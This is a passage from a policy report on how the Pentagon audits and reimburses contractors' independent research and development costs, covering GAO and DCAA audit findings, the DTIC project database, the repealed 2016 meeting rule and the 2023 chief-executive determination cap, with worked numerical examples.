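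These rules give companies a strong reason to keep lobbying bills out of their research accounts, but much less reason to leave out doubtful research. Suppose the unit is unsure whether a $1 million task counts as IR&D, and thinks auditors have a 30 percent chance of successfully challenging it. If the company includes the task, it receives $600,000 from the Navy unless a challenge succeeds, in which case it usually loses only that reimbursement. Including the task therefore gains the company $420,000 on average. The False Claims Act changes this calculation only for a company that knowingly makes a false claim.

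### How much the reviewers remove

GAO obtained DCMA figures on these reviews for forecasts that contracting officers finalized between October 2014 and February 2020. The Pentagon questioned about $630 million of the $14.4 billion in projected IR&D costs, or 4.4 percent, and eventually removed $202 million, or 1.4 percent.

The questioned costs came from 10 of 32 sets of forecast rates, which covered business segments of nine contractors. GAO's wording is somewhat unclear about whether the $14.4 billion is the total for all 32 sets or only for the 10. If it is only for the 10, the removal rate across all 32 was lower than 1.4 percent.

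Contracting officers allowed about two-thirds of the questioned amount. DCMA officials said that additional documents from the contractor often resolved the questions, as the test reports did for the radar company. Contracting officers may also have conceded some research costs to gain something else when they were negotiating a whole set of rates. The totals do not show how much was allowed for each reason.

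It would be a mistake to treat 1.4 percent as the share of research claims that were wrong. The rate depends both on how much was wrong and on how much of it the reviewers found:

removal rate = share of costs that should not be there × share of those costs that reviewers find and remove

Reviewers would remove 1.4 percent of the costs if 2 percent were improper and they removed 70 percent of those, or if 14 percent were improper and they removed 10 percent of those. The first case would mean that contractors are mostly honest, and the second that the government misses most of what they get wrong.

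A third possibility is that the audits work mainly by discouraging bad claims. A company that expects questions may drop doubtful costs before it files, so those costs never appear in the figures. A very low removal rate could therefore occur under a good audit system or under one that nobody takes seriously.

The figures also cover only forecasts, which give reviewers the least to examine because engineers have not yet done the work or filled out timesheets. A reviewer can object that a project does not qualify or that its budget is too high, but cannot discover that somebody charged the wrong job number. GAO left out both audits of actual costs, where that kind of error would show up, and the effect of violations of the accounting standards.

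The most helpful evidence would be a random sample of projects that auditors tested in full, using interviews as well as documents. The error rate in that sample would give a fair estimate for all projects. The agencies' own selections can't do this, because DCAA chooses risky costs and DCMA chooses large ones. Without a random sample, the main evidence on whether the testing is thorough comes from reviews of the auditors.

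### The quality of the audits

In the most damaging of these reviews, published in 2009, GAO examined 69 audits and related assignments from DCAA offices around the country and found serious deficiencies in 65 of them, including too little testing to support the conclusions. DCAA withdrew 80 audit reports. In 2008, GAO had confirmed complaints that supervisors at DCAA offices in California had dropped auditors' findings and changed their conclusions without enough evidence.

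GAO attributed much of the trouble to pressure to finish audits quickly. DCAA's performance measures favored output, and auditors who kept asking questions delayed contracts that other officials wanted to sign.

The review covered DCAA's work in general rather than research claims specifically, and a contractor's costs can be correct even if the auditor barely looked at them. But the findings make light testing a plausible explanation for low removal rates, at least in that period. They also show why an audit report is weak evidence unless someone occasionally checks the work behind it.

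DCAA responded by replacing measures that had rewarded speed and strengthening its internal quality reviews. Its auditors then did more work on each audit and finished fewer. By the end of fiscal year 2011, the agency had a backlog of about 25,000 audits of contractors' actual costs. It began to concentrate on larger and riskier claims and accepted many smaller ones without a full audit.

In a 2017 law, Congress generally required auditors to issue their findings within a year of receiving an adequate claim. If they miss the deadline, the audit normally counts as complete.

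There is a good case for the deadline, because old claims are hard to check once engineers have left or forgotten what they worked on, and companies cannot close their contracts while they wait. But it brings back some of the pressure that GAO had criticized. An auditor with two months left has a reason to just recalculate the overhead rate and skip the slow work of finding out what a group of engineers was doing. The reforms since 2009 have probably made the average audit better than the ones GAO examined, but it is much less clear that they have made auditors better at finding mislabelled research, which takes time and technical knowledge.

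### Direct access to company accounts

In August 2026 the Department of War proposed a faster way to get cost data. Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg's memorandum *Supplier Cost and Pricing Transparency* (2026) calls for contractors and their suppliers to provide actual cost information for negotiations over products and services worth $10 million or more. It exempts commercial off-the-shelf items.

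The memo also tells the under secretary in charge of purchasing to "explore an automated solution" that would pull cost information directly from companies' financial systems. It presents this as a way to reduce the work of complying. Thousands of companies' cost reports on major weapons programs were overdue, and Feinberg gave the companies 30 days to catch up. He also wanted officials to work with DCAA to compare actual costs with the prices paid in some sole-source purchases, where the Pentagon buys from a single company without competition.

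The Aerospace Industries Association said the approach could slow purchasing and create barriers for companies that want to work with the Pentagon, according to Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems*. John Ferrari, a retired Army major general, thought the system might standardize how companies supply cost data without giving the government unrestricted access to their books. The memo does not establish which of these effects the system would have or who would pay for it.

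Contractors had also heard the opposite message. Earlier that month, two senior officials had asked companies to suggest ways to simplify the data and audit requirements for their business systems (Vergun, 2026, *War Department Releases Open Letter to Defense Industry Stakeholders*). In September, *Three Initiatives Causing Industry New Concerns About DoD Acquisition Reforms* (Miller, 2026) described industry and purchasing experts who saw a mixed message at best, and at worst a reason for companies to leave the defense business.

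The August memo concerns cost and price data in general and does not mention research. But a link to a company's accounts could show DCAA a good deal about IR&D if it carried enough detail. DCAA could see the charges to each job number while the work was under way and send someone to ask about them that week. If a manager moved 5,000 hours from the Army contract to Project Q in the last days of the year, a simple program could flag the change. Such a program might look for patterns like the one in Newport News's budgets, which moved tanker engineering from contracts to research.

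Automated access would give auditors the company's account of its costs sooner and in more detail, but it would not make the timesheets more accurate. If an engineer charges the wrong job number from the first day, there is no suspicious transfer for auditors to find, so they would still need to talk to the engineers.

Four weeks later, the Pentagon announced its memo on moving from the government-wide Cost Accounting Standards to GAAP. Under the memo, the department would rely first on the independent audits that companies already undergo and reserve government audits for high-risk work with no alternative, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Seeks to Eliminate Industrial Base Barriers*. The memo's deadlines for action run from 7 to 180 days.

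The two memos are compatible in principle. Feinberg described an exchange in which the government drops burdensome rules and "industry shares, when asked, the cost and pricing information it already keeps". But for research claims, a company's independent auditor is a poor substitute for DCAA. That auditor tells investors whether the financial statements are accurate in all important respects. If the radar company records $10 million of Army engineering as research, the Navy overpays, but the company's total costs stay the same. The error may be too small to matter in a large company's accounts.

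Much therefore depends on whether the Pentagon classes research claims as high-risk. It arguably should, because the company decides what to label as research, and a wrong label can shift costs from one customer to another without changing the total. A company with no cost-reimbursement contracts has less opportunity to gain from mislabeling, so relying on its ordinary auditor would be less risky.

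### What an accepted claim proves

When auditors test a research claim properly, invoices, payroll records and recalculation give the government good evidence that the company spent the money and divided the cost by the method it had disclosed. The evidence that the money went to the stated project is weaker because much of it comes from timesheets, but floor checks and interviews can make it reasonably strong.

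If officials accept a claim without testing its research costs, they are relying on little more than the company's certificate. A research total that the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) has accepted can include both tested and untested costs, so its reliability depends on how much of it the auditors tested.

Neither kind of acceptance shows whether the research was good. DCAA's three questions do not concern the results. DCMA's engineers may notice that a project makes no technical sense when they interview its leaders, but their task is to decide whether the work qualifies and whether its cost is reasonable, and even sound research often fails to achieve its aims.

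Suppose the new antenna material cracks in cold weather. The company might have discovered this through careful experiments that will save the next team years of work, or it might have tested the material so badly that nobody can tell why it cracked. If the engineers worked the same hours and the laboratory sent the same bills, Project P costs $11 million either way, and the auditor has no reason to treat the two claims differently.

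## The Pentagon's database of contractor research projects

The audit of Project P shows roughly what the antenna research cost. A Pentagon engineer can find out what the research is about by searching a database that DTIC runs. Large contractors must describe each of their projects there to be reimbursed.

Contractors once reported their projects voluntarily. In 2004 DTIC only "strongly encouraged" them to send in descriptions, according to its *Independent Research and Development (IR&D) Database*. The Pentagon had cut back its technical exchanges with industry in the 1990s, partly to protect contractors' independence, and no longer knew about much of their research. On January 30, 2012, it published a rule that made payment depend on reporting. In *New DOD Rule Supports Independent Research, Development*, Pellerin (2012) reported a senior official's view that the rule would improve communication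 between the government and industry.

Financial incentives were much more effective than encouragement at getting contractors to submit projects to the database. A senior research official told GAO that submissions rose from under 1,000 a year to between 5,000 and 7,000.

### Who has to report

The duty applies to major contractors, which are companies that charged more than $11 million of IR&D and bid and proposal costs to covered Pentagon contracts in the previous fiscal year. Covered contracts include subcontracts, but not small purchases or fixed-price contracts without cost incentives. Divisions that charged less than $1.1 million don't count toward the $11 million.

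The radar company charged $15 million of research to its Navy contract, so it qualifies on that contract alone. The $5 million it charged to the Army contract doesn't count, because the Army pays a fixed price. Suppose another company has three divisions, which charged $6 million, $4.5 million and $1 million to covered contracts. These add up to $11.5 million, but the company leaves out the smallest division, so its total is $10.5 million and it does not have to report.

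The test depends on how much a company charges to these contracts, which can be far less than it spends on research. A company could spend $500 million a year on research without having to describe any of its projects if it sold to the Pentagon only at fixed prices.

Smaller contractors may report voluntarily, but few seem to. The Department of Defense noted in a final rule on IR&D costs, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023), that 31 contractors had made 99 percent of the submissions. The department also said it had no list of the smaller contractors with research programs, so it cannot tell how much of their work is missing from the database.

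DTIC collects the entries through a website called the Defense Innovation Marketplace. Early on, more than half of the projects came from companies with no duty to report, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Large contractors had until the end of their 2014 fiscal years to enter their projects from 2012 and 2013, which may explain why the mix was different at first.

The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 31*, which contracting officers have had to follow since February 1, 2026, keeps the reporting condition, both dollar thresholds and the deadlines. The main change from the Department of Defense's *Subpart 231.2—Contracts with Commercial Organizations* (2023) is that the encouragement to smaller contractors has moved from the regulation to the accompanying guidance for officials. The new text also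 lists divisions below $1.1 million under the heading "covered segment", although it exempts them in the same sentence. This looks like a drafting error, and it has little effect because the $11 million test still excludes those divisions.

### What the company enters

DTIC described the original form in *Independent Research & Development (IR&D)*, the Defense Innovation Marketplace's 2012 instructions. The radar company might have filled it in for Project P as follows.

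| Required field | Possible entry for Project P |
|---|---|
| Title | Low-loss antenna material |
| Status | New start |
| Expected spending, in thousands of dollars | 10,000 |
| Technology area | Materials and processes |
| Technology readiness level expected at year's end | 4 |
| Summary of one or two sentences | "We are testing a material that could make radar antennas lighter." |
| Keywords | Antenna, radar, composite |
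| Description of up to 10,000 characters, or attached documents | The problem, the approach and the possible military benefit |
| Contacts | The lead engineer and the person who filed the entry |

The technology readiness level is a nine-step scale of maturity. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 4, the basic components work together in a laboratory, and at level 9, the finished system has worked on real missions. The company can also give its own project number and name the military organizations most likely to benefit.

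The first entry is due within three months after the end of the fiscal year in which the company first spends money on the project. The company then updates the entry every year and files a final version when the project ends. If nothing has changed, it can resubmit the old text with a note saying so.

A company that wants reimbursement for a project has to report it, however small. If the company cancels a project after spending very little, DTIC still expects an entry but accepts two or three sentences.

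Contractors cannot look up their own entries after filing them. To correct a mistake, a company has to send the record number to an administrator at DTIC. DTIC ran more than 320,000 searches of the database in 2019, and its officials told GAO that they searched it only to make such edits.

Classified projects are exempt, and companies may not attach classified documents to their other entries. For a classified project, the company follows whatever process its contracting officer used before the 2012 rule. The database therefore omits some military research, and a contractor may be working on a subject even if a search for it finds nothing.

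### Who may read the entries

Only Pentagon civilian employees and members of the armed forces can search the database. According to the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Government Portal*, they must explain how the information would support their work, and the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC) vets each request. Contractors who work inside Pentagon offices are not allowed to see the entries. An official who reveals a company's confidential information can be fined or imprisoned under the Trade Secrets Act and will lose their job.

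These limits protect companies from their competitors, but they also keep the public from checking the database. An outside researcher cannot find out whether Project P has an entry or whether the description matches the work. Outsiders know about the contents mostly from the Pentagon's own summaries and from GAO.

The size of the collection is uncertain. In August 2026 the portal advertised more than 71,130 projects. GAO counted 13,679 projects that contractors completed from 2014 to 2018, or about 2,700 a year. At that rate, contractors would have completed roughly half the advertised total since 2012. The portal probably counts a project again each time its owner files an update.

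### Dollar figures that need not match the books

The company enters the approximate amount it expects to spend in the current fiscal year. If it expects to spend $2 million this year and $1 million next year on a $3 million project, it enters $2 million now and $1 million in the next update.

Pentagon officials use the figure only to judge a project's size. DCAA tells its auditors not to expect the amounts to match a contractor's claim for actual costs. The radar company forecast $10 million for Project P and spent $11 million, but the difference would not count as a reporting error.

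The database therefore gives auditors a list of projects to compare with the accounts, but no second measure of cost. An auditor can check that each project in the claim has an entry and that the two descriptions agree. If the company's accounting records describe Project P as work on antenna materials and its entry describes a new aircraft seat, DCAA wants the auditor to tell the contracting officer. But the entry would not change if engineers charged $2 million of Army work to Project P.

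### What a missing entry costs

A DCAA official told GAO that a project's costs are automatically unallowable if the company fails to register it, keep the entry current or mark it complete. Suppose the radar company forgets to enter Project Q, which cost $15 million. The company would lose the $9 million it had charged to the Navy contract, even if it spent the full $15 million on real research. The Army would still pay the same fixed price.

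The company could also owe a penalty of up to another $9 million, according to the Defense Innovation Marketplace's FAQ and an earlier edition of DCAA's audit guidance. Both classify the costs of unreported projects as "expressly unallowable".

DCAA advised auditors in 2014 to consider reducing the research costs in a company's forecast rates if managers said they did not intend to report projects to the database, or if they had failed to report before and had done nothing about it. Auditors could also treat a lack of adequate controls as a deficiency in the company's accounting system.

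A company would probably file an entry for Project Q to avoid losing $9 million, but it has little reason to write a good one, because reimbursement depends mainly on whether the entry exists and is up to date.

### What GAO found in the entries

In 2020 GAO used the database to examine how much of contractors' research served the Pentagon's priorities and how ambitious that research was.

GAO compared all 2,242 projects that contractors completed in fiscal year 2018 with the Pentagon's ten modernization priorities, which included hypersonics, cyber and artificial intelligence. It found that 38 percent of the projects matched at least one priority.

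The other 62 percent may still be useful to the Pentagon, which does not want contractors to work only on its top priorities. One company pointed out that the list of priorities left out Army needs such as new combat vehicles and long-range missiles. Contractors also told GAO that technologies such as quantum science would take years to develop, and that to stay profitable they had to meet the Pentagon's existing needs.

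GAO concluded that industry had responded to the priorities "by investing almost 40 percent of its IR&D funding" in related technologies. Its evidence does not support this, because it counted projects rather than dollars. The matching projects would account for 65 percent of the money if they cost three times as much as the others on average, but only 17 percent if they cost a third as much. Companies had also probably chosen many of the projects they finished in 2018 before the Pentagon published the strategy behind the priorities that January, so a match does not show that they were responding to it.

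GAO drew a random sample of 444 projects completed from 2014 to 2018. Two reviewers read each entry independently and agreed on a label, with help from GAO's scientists and engineers. They called a project disruptive if it carried a higher risk of failure but might produce a breakthrough in the long term, and incremental if it was lower-risk, near-term work.

| Fiscal year | Projects completed | Projects sampled | Incremental (percent) | Disruptive (percent) | Not classifiable (percent) |
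|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3,403 | 90 | 59 | 10 | 31 |
| 2015 | 2,915 | 89 | 58 | 22 | 19 |
| 2016 | 2,872 | 89 | 71 | 12 | 17 |
| 2017 | 2,247 | 88 | 82 | 8 | 10 |
| 2018 | 2,242 | 88 | 72 | 15 | 14 |
| All years | 13,679 | 444 | 67 | 14 | 19 |

Over all five years, the 95 percent confidence interval is 63 to 71 percent for the incremental share and 11 to 17 percent for the disruptive share. The figures for single years are much less precise, with margins of error of about 10 percentage points for the incremental share.

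The share of incremental projects seems to have risen between 2014 and 2017, but the share that reviewers could not classify fell by almost as much. Companies may just have described the same kind of work more clearly.

GAO compared the 14 percent of contractor projects classed as disruptive with spending at successful commercial companies, which generally put about 20 percent of their research money into disruptive work. Without the projects that reviewers could not classify, the contractors' share rises to 17 percent, and the gap looks small. Either way, the comparison is weak because it sets a share of projects against a share of money.

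The reviewers also sorted the sample into the four kinds of work that qualify as IR&D. They labelled 41 percent of the projects development, 29 percent applied research, 15 percent concept studies and 3 percent basic research. The remaining 12 or 13 percent either fit none of the categories or were described in too little detail to classify.

GAO counted projects and left their costs out of its analysis because the cost data were unreliable, with many completed projects listed at an estimated cost of $1. The number of completed projects fell by about a third from 2014 to 2018, while the Pentagon's reimbursements for IR&D grew by about 12 percent a year. Contractors may have moved to fewer, larger projects, or the difference may come from how they divided and reported their work, but it is hard to tell which without reliable costs for each project.

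### Who used the information

Few offices searched the database. The Air Force made more than 55 percent of the searches in 2019, not counting DTIC's own. Most came from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which used the entries to decide which projects to discuss at its technical meetings with contractors.

This is a sensible use, and it doesn't require accurate cost figures. An engineer who finds Project P in a search can call the person named in the entry and ask how the material performs.

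The Pentagon made much less use of the database in planning its own research. A 1999 instruction required officials to consider contractors' projects when planning and budgeting for research, but the Pentagon dropped this requirement in 2014. One senior official argued that the database had replaced the requirement as a way to keep officials informed. GAO examined four recent science and technology strategies from the Pentagon and the military services and found no sign that the planners had considered contractors' projects. Army and Navy research officials confirmed that they did not review the projects for this purpose.

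### Why companies write so little

Contractors told GAO that they had to keep classified information and trade secrets out of their project descriptions. DTIC officials sympathized but noted that they could restrict access. Criminal penalties for disclosure may not fully reassure a company, because an official who has read about its new antenna material, for example, could remember the idea when writing the requirements for a competition open to its rivals.

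Companies also doubted that the Pentagon would use more information to plan its research, and suspected that the information would mainly help auditors. They had some reason to worry, since if the radar company wrote that Project Q would solve a problem in the airline's weather radar, an auditor might ask whether the airline contract required the work. An entry about "advanced signal processing" would not raise that question. The more candid entry would be more useful to both engineers and auditors, but riskier for the company.

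Another objection was that new reporting requirements could interfere with contractors' freedom to choose their projects. If a new field required companies to state which Pentagon priority a project served, managers might avoid projects for which they would have to answer "none", even if the answer had no effect on payment.

Contractors also said that reporting more would take more staff time. The official estimate of the existing burden is very low. In its *Information Collection Requirement; Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS)* (2024), the Department of Defense expected 79 contractors to file 5,279 entries a year at half an hour each, or 2,640 hours in total. If 31 of them still filed 99 percent of the entries, they would average about 170 each, and the other 48 would file about one each.

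Half an hour may be enough to update an old entry, but it seems short for a new project if engineers have to write the description and lawyers have to check it for trade secrets. Even ten hours per entry at $200 an hour would cost contractors a total of about $10.6 million a year, or about a quarter of 1 percent of the $4 billion or more that the Pentagon reimburses. Burden alone is therefore a poor argument against asking for somewhat better entries, especially from companies that already track their costs by project.

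### What came of GAO's recommendations

GAO recommended that the Pentagon review contractors' projects every year when it plans its own research. GAO also asked DTIC to consider collecting four more facts about each project: any link to a modernization priority, which of the four kinds of IR&D it was, whether it was incremental or disruptive, and its actual cost at completion. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations.

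The annual review would have required a new instruction. In March 2022 officials had a draft and expected to finish it by June. They later moved the date to December 2023, and in July 2023 they told GAO they were about to start reviewing the instruction. GAO's last published update, from that month, lists the recommendation as open. A commercial catalogue of standards still listed *DoD Policy for Oversight of Independent Research and Development (IR&D)* (2020) as the current version in June 2026, so the Pentagon has apparently not issued the revision.

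The recommendation about the database had a better result, at least formally. DTIC met with contractors and Pentagon users in December 2020 and then proposed changes to the fields for priorities, research category, type of innovation and cost. The acting director of defense research and engineering for research and technology endorsed the proposals in June 2021, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

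GAO had asked DTIC only to assess whether to collect the information, so GAO could close the recommendation before any contractor filled in a new field. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the fields changed, because companies need a PIN to reach the form. In July 2026 the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Industry Portal* still offered contractors instructions from January 2017, more than three years before GAO's review. DTIC may have changed the form without updating the instructions, or it may not have changed the form at all.

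## Required meetings and chief executives' determinations as tests of relevance

A Pentagon engineer who searches DTIC's database usually learns about a project only after the company has started spending on it. In 2015 Frank Kendall, then the under secretary in charge of purchasing, planned to make payment depend on companies telling officials about projects earlier.

The existing test of relevance was easy to pass. A project had to be of potential interest to the Pentagon, and the regulation listed seven kinds of activity that counted, including work that would make weapons cheaper. Contracting officers compared contractors' projects with the list.

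### Kendall's case for earlier meetings

Kendall announced the change in April 2015 as part of Better Buying Power 3.0, the third edition of a program to improve Pentagon purchasing. He thought the department had been too relaxed for two decades about what research it reimbursed, according to Federal News Network's *DoD’s Better Buying Power 3.0 raises cyber as a core acquisition concern*. He said companies had used the money to strengthen their competitive position, without much evidence that the government got value in return.

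He gave two examples. Some companies made tiny investments meant more to create intellectual property than to advance technology. Others promised in their bids to spend future IR&D money on the work, which made their offers look cheaper.

Suppose a company needs $100 million to develop a radar. It bids $80 million and promises to do the other $20 million of work as IR&D. If its existing Navy contract covers 60 percent of its research costs, the Navy pays $12 million of the $20 million through overhead, so the offer saves the government $8 million rather than $20 million. The Pentagon later proposed that officials adjust for such promises when comparing bids for major programs. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, reported in 2017 that the American Bar Association's public contract section, an industry council and several law firms opposed the idea.

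In April, Kendall described the new requirement as a kind of sign-off that was easy to get because "anybody, anywhere in the Defense Department" could give it. He had dropped that description by August, when he explained his reasoning in a white paper, *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Independent Research and Development* (Kendall, 2015). He argued that IR&D is most effective when companies and the department know what the other is doing. A company that talks to the Air Force first might learn that an Air Force laboratory has already tested the company's new antenna material, or that the Air Force plans to buy antennas that could use it.

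The white paper said the Pentagon did not intend to make companies seek approval or to reduce their independence. But it called the meetings an opportunity to "inform and align" the direction of the Pentagon and industry. Companies could reasonably ask how the Pentagon would align their research without influencing their choice of projects.

### The meeting rule and its repeal

The rule took effect on November 4, 2016. It applied to major contractors' projects that began in their 2017 fiscal years or later. Before spending anything on a project, the contractor had to discuss it with a technical or operational Pentagon employee who knew about related work. It then had to enter the employee's name and the date of the meeting in DTIC's database.

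If the radar company had skipped the meeting for the $10 million Project P, it could have lost the $6 million it expected to charge to its Navy contract. An auditor could easily have checked the meeting by comparing its date with the first timesheets and calling the official. But the entry would have looked the same whether the official had praised the project or called it a waste of money.

Nine organizations and individuals commented on the draft, and three supported it. Some of the objections concerned the influence officials would have on companies' research. A commenter who liked the rule's goals predicted that companies would move toward projects that interested "identifiable DoD officials". Another commenter doubted that the officials at these meetings would share the Pentagon's long-term priorities.

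Other commenters thought the meetings would be hard to arrange because officials might be too busy or refuse to meet, and the company would bear the loss. A contractor whose customers included a large Army engineering center would have an advantage over one without such contact. Several also argued that the rule brought back the technical reviews that Congress had abandoned in the early 1990s.

The Department of Defense replied that the meeting was "not a de facto approval process". The rule required only a conversation, and the official had no power to reject the project. The department named an office that would help companies find someone to talk to, and it dropped a proposed requirement to file a summary of each project's results.

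It refused to exempt small projects because a dollar threshold would depend on speculative estimates of their cost. This was a weak reason, since companies already had to enter each project's expected spending for the year in the same database.

The department was right about what the rule required, but the objection about influence is still valid. The official at the meeting may work for the company's main customer. If a Navy engineer shows no interest in Project P, its managers may cancel it even though they are free to continue. That would sometimes save money, because the engineer knows something the company doesn't, but sometimes the company would abandon a good idea that one engineer failed to appreciate. The rule gave the Pentagon no way to tell how often each happened.

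The Pentagon began to relax the requirement within a month. On December 1, 2016, it issued a deviation that let companies hold the meeting after they had started spending. Kendall also sent a memo repeating that the meetings were not an approval process. Not everyone in the department seems to have followed the change. Ka’iliwai's *Enhancing Effectiveness of Independent Research and Development (IRAD)*, a Pacific Command presentation about a January 2017 memo from Kendall, still described the meeting as something that had to happen before a project began.

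On September 14, 2017, another deviation waived the requirement altogether, and the Department of Defense repealed it on August 24, 2018. A task force on regulatory reform had called the rule "outmoded" and said the department could achieve the same purpose by other means. In the repeal notice, the department also pointed out that companies usually combine all their projects into one billing rate, so a company would have to discuss every project in the rate. Many companies had close to 100 projects or more.

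The department estimated that the repeal would save the public $1.7 million a year, or roughly $760 per project if contractors start about as many projects each year as the 2,242 they completed in 2018. By that estimate, the burden was small compared with the billions of dollars the Pentagon reimbursed. A better reason for the repeal was that it let companies make early decisions about research without involving the government.

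### What Congress put in its place

Congress had already taken the opposite approach in section 824 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017, which became law on December 23, 2016, seven weeks after the meeting rule took effect. Section 824 rewrote the IR&D statute, removing the list of seven activities and giving the company's chief executive a role in deciding what was relevant.

Under the amended statute in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not write rules that infringe on a contractor's freedom to choose its technologies if the contractor's chief executive determines that the spending will advance the department's needs "for future technology and advanced capability". These are the needs the Pentagon has communicated to industry.

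The statute still allows the Pentagon to check that a company really incurred its IR&D costs and to set up regular exchanges of information with contractors about needs and progress. The Pentagon can therefore ask what a project is and whether its cost belongs in the research pool, but it has much less room to question the company's choice of project.

The Pentagon took more than six years to put section 824 into its regulations, publishing a proposal in September 2021 and a final rule in January 2023. Until then, the regulation kept the old list, so GAO could still describe reviews of potential interest in 2020. The final rule ended the contracting officer's duty to judge potential interest.

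### The cap on payment

The 2023 rule uses the chief executive's determination to limit what the Pentagon pays. The IR&D cost allowable under a company's Pentagon contracts cannot exceed the lesser of two amounts:

cap = min(s × T, D)

Here T is the company's total IR&D cost, s is the share allocable to Pentagon contracts, and D is the amount the chief executive has determined will advance the Pentagon's needs.

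The radar unit spends $25 million on research, and its Navy and Army contracts bear 80 percent of that, or $20 million. The cap depends on which projects the chief executive includes.

| Projects in the determination | Amount determined ($ million) | Pentagon contracts' share of all research ($ million) | Cap ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Q only | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| P only | 10 | 20 | 10 |
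| Neither | 0 | 20 | 0 |

If the chief executive includes only Project Q, the cap is $5 million below the Pentagon contracts' usual share. Spreading the reduction proportionally would lower the charge to the Navy contract from $15 million to $11.25 million. The Army's fixed price would stay the same.

The formula compares the full cost of the relevant projects with only the Pentagon's share of the cost of all projects, so it allows the radar unit the same $5 million of unrelated research as the military relationship test of the 1970s did.

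The more business a company has outside the Pentagon, the more research its chief executive can leave out of the determination before the cap has any effect. If Pentagon contracts bear half of the company's research costs, the executive can leave out half of the research. If they bear all of the costs, every dollar left out reduces the allowable amount by a dollar. The cap is therefore strictest for companies that work only for the Pentagon, although their research is the most likely to be relevant.

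It is unclear whether the cap applies to smaller contractors. Some commenters asked the department to limit the determination to major contractors. The department answered that the rule's paragraph on reporting projects to DTIC applies only to major contractors, but the cap is in the next paragraph, which has no such limit. Read literally, that paragraph could leave a small company with no allowable IR&D if its chief executive does not know about the determination.

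A contractor that lost money in this way might argue that the cap goes beyond the statute, which requires the Pentagon to treat IR&D costs as allowable and uses the determination only to protect a company's choices. The government could reply that Congress protected those choices only when a chief executive had made a determination. The Department of War's *Class Deviation*, in force since February 2026, rewords the cap slightly but does not settle the question.

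### From the 2021 proposal to the 2023 rule

The Department of Defense had first proposed a stricter version. No contractor could have recovered its IR&D costs unless its chief executive had made the determination. Major contractors would also have had to state in DTIC's database, for each project begun since October 2017, that the chief executive had made the determination. The department expected 69 companies to file 6,244 of these statements a year, about 90 each, and allowed one hour for each.

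Financial Executives International's *CGB Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Incurred Independent Research and Development Costs* argued that a chief technology officer might know the projects better than the chief executive, and asked the Pentagon to let companies delegate the determination. The association also wanted contracting officers to be able to accept research costs based on the determination if the company had an approved accounting system. It worried that auditors would instead demand documents linking each project to the Pentagon's needs, which it called "creative audit scrutiny".

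The department rejected both requests. The statute names the chief executive, and officials still have to ask whether costs are reasonable even after approving the accounting system. The department also refused to change "will advance" to "are reasonably expected to" advance, although nobody can know beforehand that a research project will succeed.

The Department of Defense dropped the duty to submit statements, explaining that the statute did not require companies to submit them and that payment would no longer depend on whether they had. Both points are true, but the statute doesn't forbid such a duty, and it expressly allows the department to collect information about contractors' progress. At $200 an hour, the 6,244 statements would have cost about $1.2 million a year, which was not prohibitive.

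### What auditors can still check

An auditor can ask to see the determination even though the company did not have to submit it. The cap depends on an amount the chief executive has determined, so a company with no determination has trouble showing that the amount is more than zero. Redstone GCI's *CEOs Need to Document That IR&D Projects Advance the Needs of DoD* predicted that DCAA would question the costs in that case and might also distrust a determination made after year-end. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has a reason to stress the risk, but its reading fits the text.

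The auditor can check whether the chief executive made the determination, when, and which projects it covers. If it covers Project P but not Project Q, and the company has claimed the costs of both, the auditor can recalculate the cap.

The auditor can also look for a link between each project and the Pentagon's stated needs. The rule refers companies to a DTIC website about "communities of interest", groups organized around fields of technology. Redstone GCI advised companies to keep screenshots of the site in case it changes before the audit. Companies can easily connect almost any engineering project to such a page. The rule does not specify how much detail a determination needs, so one sentence covering a hundred projects might be enough.

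An auditor who thinks the chief executive is wrong has few options. Disallowing Project P because the Navy has no use for the material would replace the company's choice with the auditor's, which Congress meant to prevent. The auditor would have a stronger case with an internal email in which the chief executive called the project useful only to airlines, because it would suggest that the company had made the determination in bad faith. Auditors are unlikely to find many such emails.

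### How much a determination proves

A chief executive has a financial reason to include doubtful projects. In the radar unit, leaving out Project Q would lower the cap by $10 million, while including it costs almost nothing. How much the determination tells an outsider therefore depends on how often the chief executive would include a project that had no military use:

odds of relevance after the determination = odds before × (chance of including a relevant project ÷ chance of including an irrelevant one)

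Suppose an official thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a project is relevant, and the chief executive includes every relevant project. The determination raises the official's estimate to only 72 percent if the chief executive would also include 90 percent of irrelevant projects, but to 89 percent if the chief executive would include only 30 percent of them. Nobody outside the companies knows which inclusion rate is closer to the truth, because the Pentagon doesn't collect the determinations and cannot count how many projects chief executives leave out.

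The slack in the cap should make some chief executives more honest in their determinations. A chief executive whose company does half its business with airlines can admit that a project is useless to the Pentagon without losing any money. A determination from a company that sells only to the Pentagon deserves more suspicion, although an outsider could have guessed that most of its research was military.

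There is a strong case for leaving the choice to the company despite this weakness. The Pentagon pays for IR&D partly to get ideas its own officials have missed, and it would lose much of that benefit if they could veto projects that did not fit their plans. Only 38 percent of the projects completed in 2018 matched a published priority, so a test based on those priorities would have excluded the rest.

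The company also has a reason to choose well, since it wants to win the next contract. NDIA's *Independent Research and Development* made a related argument against Kendall's approach. The association, which represents defense companies, wanted the Pentagon to tell industry clearly what it needed and reward innovation when it awarded contracts. This would influence research without anyone having to judge each project at the start.

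That incentive is weaker for a company with no serious rivals, and it does not address Kendall's complaint about companies that do research mainly to acquire intellectual property. Such research can be very useful to the company while making later purchases more expensive for the government. But officials judging a project before it starts would probably struggle to tell whether the company mainly wants intellectual property or a better product, because the same experiment can improve a radar and produce a patent.

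Independence is a good reason to keep officials from choosing the projects, but it hardly justifies letting companies keep the determinations in their own files. Each major contractor could submit one signed list a year, before most of the spending, of the projects its chief executive had included and left out. This would take far less work than 6,244 separate statements and would not let officials reject a project. The Pentagon still could not tell whether a chief executive was right about Project Q, but an auditor would know that the company had written its justification before the questions began.

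## Companies outside the cost rules, including AI developers

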